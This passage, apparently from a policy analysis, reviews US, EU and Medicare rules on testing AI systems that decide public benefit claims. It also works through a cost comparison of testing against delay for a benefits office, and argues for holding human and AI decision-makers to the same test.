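OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum on buying language models, adds to these rules and is due to expire after two years. Agencies must ask vendors for accuracy and bias benchmark scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These scores can help an agency choose which products to test, but they can't replace a test on its own claims.

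The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for language-model contracts in June 2026. Under the draft, a vendor would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ended the contract for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This is fair to the vendor, but a benefits office should also have the right to suspend a faulty system immediately. Otherwise, the system could keep making wrong decisions while the vendor tries to fix it.

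### The EU AI Act and Medicare's rules

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its advice, override its output and stop it.

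Neither article applied to these systems in December 2026. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards. Without them, a vendor could argue that matching workers' accuracy is "appropriate", however serious the consequences of its system's errors.

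In Medicare Advantage, a clinician must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, and patients can appeal. The government proposed specific guardrails for AI in these plans, but CMS (2025) decided not to finalize them. The rules for the WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare go further, since accuracy affects the contractors' quality scores. M-25-21 could also apply to WISeR, because it classifies allocating care in public insurance as high-impact by default. CMS might argue that the AI is not the principal basis for a refusal, because a clinician confirms each one.

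| Rule | Accuracy | Cost of error | Fallback | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Testing, with no minimum | Impact assessment, with no weights for errors | Fail-safe where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
| M-25-22 | Tests on the agency's own data | Reviews of risk, with no weights for errors | Return to an earlier version encouraged | Only through compliance with M-25-21 |
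| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | An appropriate level, which the provider declares | No weights for errors | People can override or stop the system | None in these articles |
| Medicare Advantage | No test of the AI | No weights for errors | Clinician reviews refusals | Appeal |
| WISeR | Part of the quality score | No weights for errors | Clinician confirms refusals | Resubmission, or appeal after treatment |

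None of these rules would require the benefits office to compare the harm from the AI's errors with the harm from its workers' errors. If the office wants that comparison, it has to write it into the contract.

### When testing does more harm than good

Strict tests can also do harm by delaying useful systems. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars could lead to many avoidable deaths if cars only somewhat safer than human drivers were available sooner. Paperwork adds to the delay. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors can struggle to follow layers of AI guidance added to ordinary purchasing rules.

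The benefits office can estimate what a delay would cost. Suppose the AI spares each claimant a month's wait, which would do $20 of harm on average. A year's use is then worth $2.0 million. If the pilot and the capped rollout hold back the equivalent of six months' use, claimants lose $1.0 million. The investigations cost another $0.6 million, so testing a system that turns out to be as good as the workers costs $1.6 million in total.

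The system might instead be the one that makes 4,000 wrongful denials. Its errors cost $7.5 million a year more than the workers', so an office that deployed it untested and took a year to find out would cause a net loss of $5.5 million, even after counting the faster decisions. Testing is therefore worthwhile when:

q × L > (1 − q) × D + T

Here q is the chance that the system is harmful, L is the net loss the test would prevent, D is the benefit lost by delaying a good system, and T is the cost of the investigations. With L at $5.5 million, D at $1.0 million and T at $0.6 million, the full test pays only if q is above about 25%. An office with good evidence from similar offices might reasonably estimate a lower chance.

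But the office could choose a cheaper test instead of none. The AI and the workers disagree on only about 390 of the 7,800 claims. Rechecking just those would cost about $160,000 and show the difference between the cost of the AI's errors and the cost of the workers' errors. If this took two months and the office then skipped the slow rollout, the test would be worth its cost whenever q was above about 8%. The office would not learn how many severe errors the AI and the workers both make, and without the slow rollout, a new fault could hurt more people before anyone stopped it.

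If a month's wait does $100 of harm to each applicant, faster decisions are worth $10 million a year, which outweighs the $7.5 million of extra harm from the bad system. Real delays can be that costly. In the study by Autor and colleagues, the extra wait cost disability applicants $178 a year each, or $17.8 million a year for 100,000 applicants. But a wrongful denial of disability benefits probably also costs far more than $3,000, so the office would have to estimate the cost of both delays and wrongful denials.

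The office might get both speed and safety by having the AI pay the claims it considers eligible at once and send the rest to workers. Most claimants would then get a fast answer, and the AI would deny nobody. Claimants it wrongly flags would still wait. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, gives the example of a system that mistakes a valid application for a suspicious one and so delays help. An average waiting time can hide such cases, so the office should also report the longest waits.

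The Swedish trial had a similar drawback, since AI-supported screening might have found about 74 more cancers among the women in the standard group. But nobody knew that in advance, and nobody could have learned it as reliably without a comparison group. Kalra and Groves assume that the machine is already somewhat safer, but an acceptance test is mainly meant to find out whether it is.

### The same test for human offices

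Zerilli and colleagues warn of a double standard in which people demand more of machines than of human decision-makers, especially in explaining decisions. There is evidence that people do judge machines' mistakes more harshly. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make even small errors often abandoned it for worse human forecasts. But later research found that in some settings people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Setting the conditions before the test makes either reaction less likely to decide the outcome.

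The fixed limits can hold the AI to a higher standard than the workers, unlike the cost condition, which compares the two directly and allows the AI a margin. Suppose the workers make severe errors on 2 in 1,000 claims and the AI on 1.5. The AI exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000, but rejecting it would leave claimants worse off. When the workers fail a fixed limit, the office should use their measured rate as the limit. The pilot provides that rate, because investigators recheck every claim that either the workers or the AI denied.

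Many human offices would fail other parts of the test. A worker who is wrong on 7% of claims may serve thousands of people before anyone notices, and an office that trained everyone from a faulty manual may have no list of the claims the manual affected. An office can't stop using its workers when they fail, because somebody has to decide the claims, but it can retrain them, recheck their denials and reopen old cases. The monthly sample should therefore cover workers' decisions as well as the AI's.

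The cap on volume is needed because one model can take over most of an office's claims at once, and the return to human work is rehearsed because dismissed staff are hard to replace. The same reasons can justify these safeguards when people do the work. For example, a weekly cap would have protected families when HMRC gave its Child Benefit checks to temporary staff.
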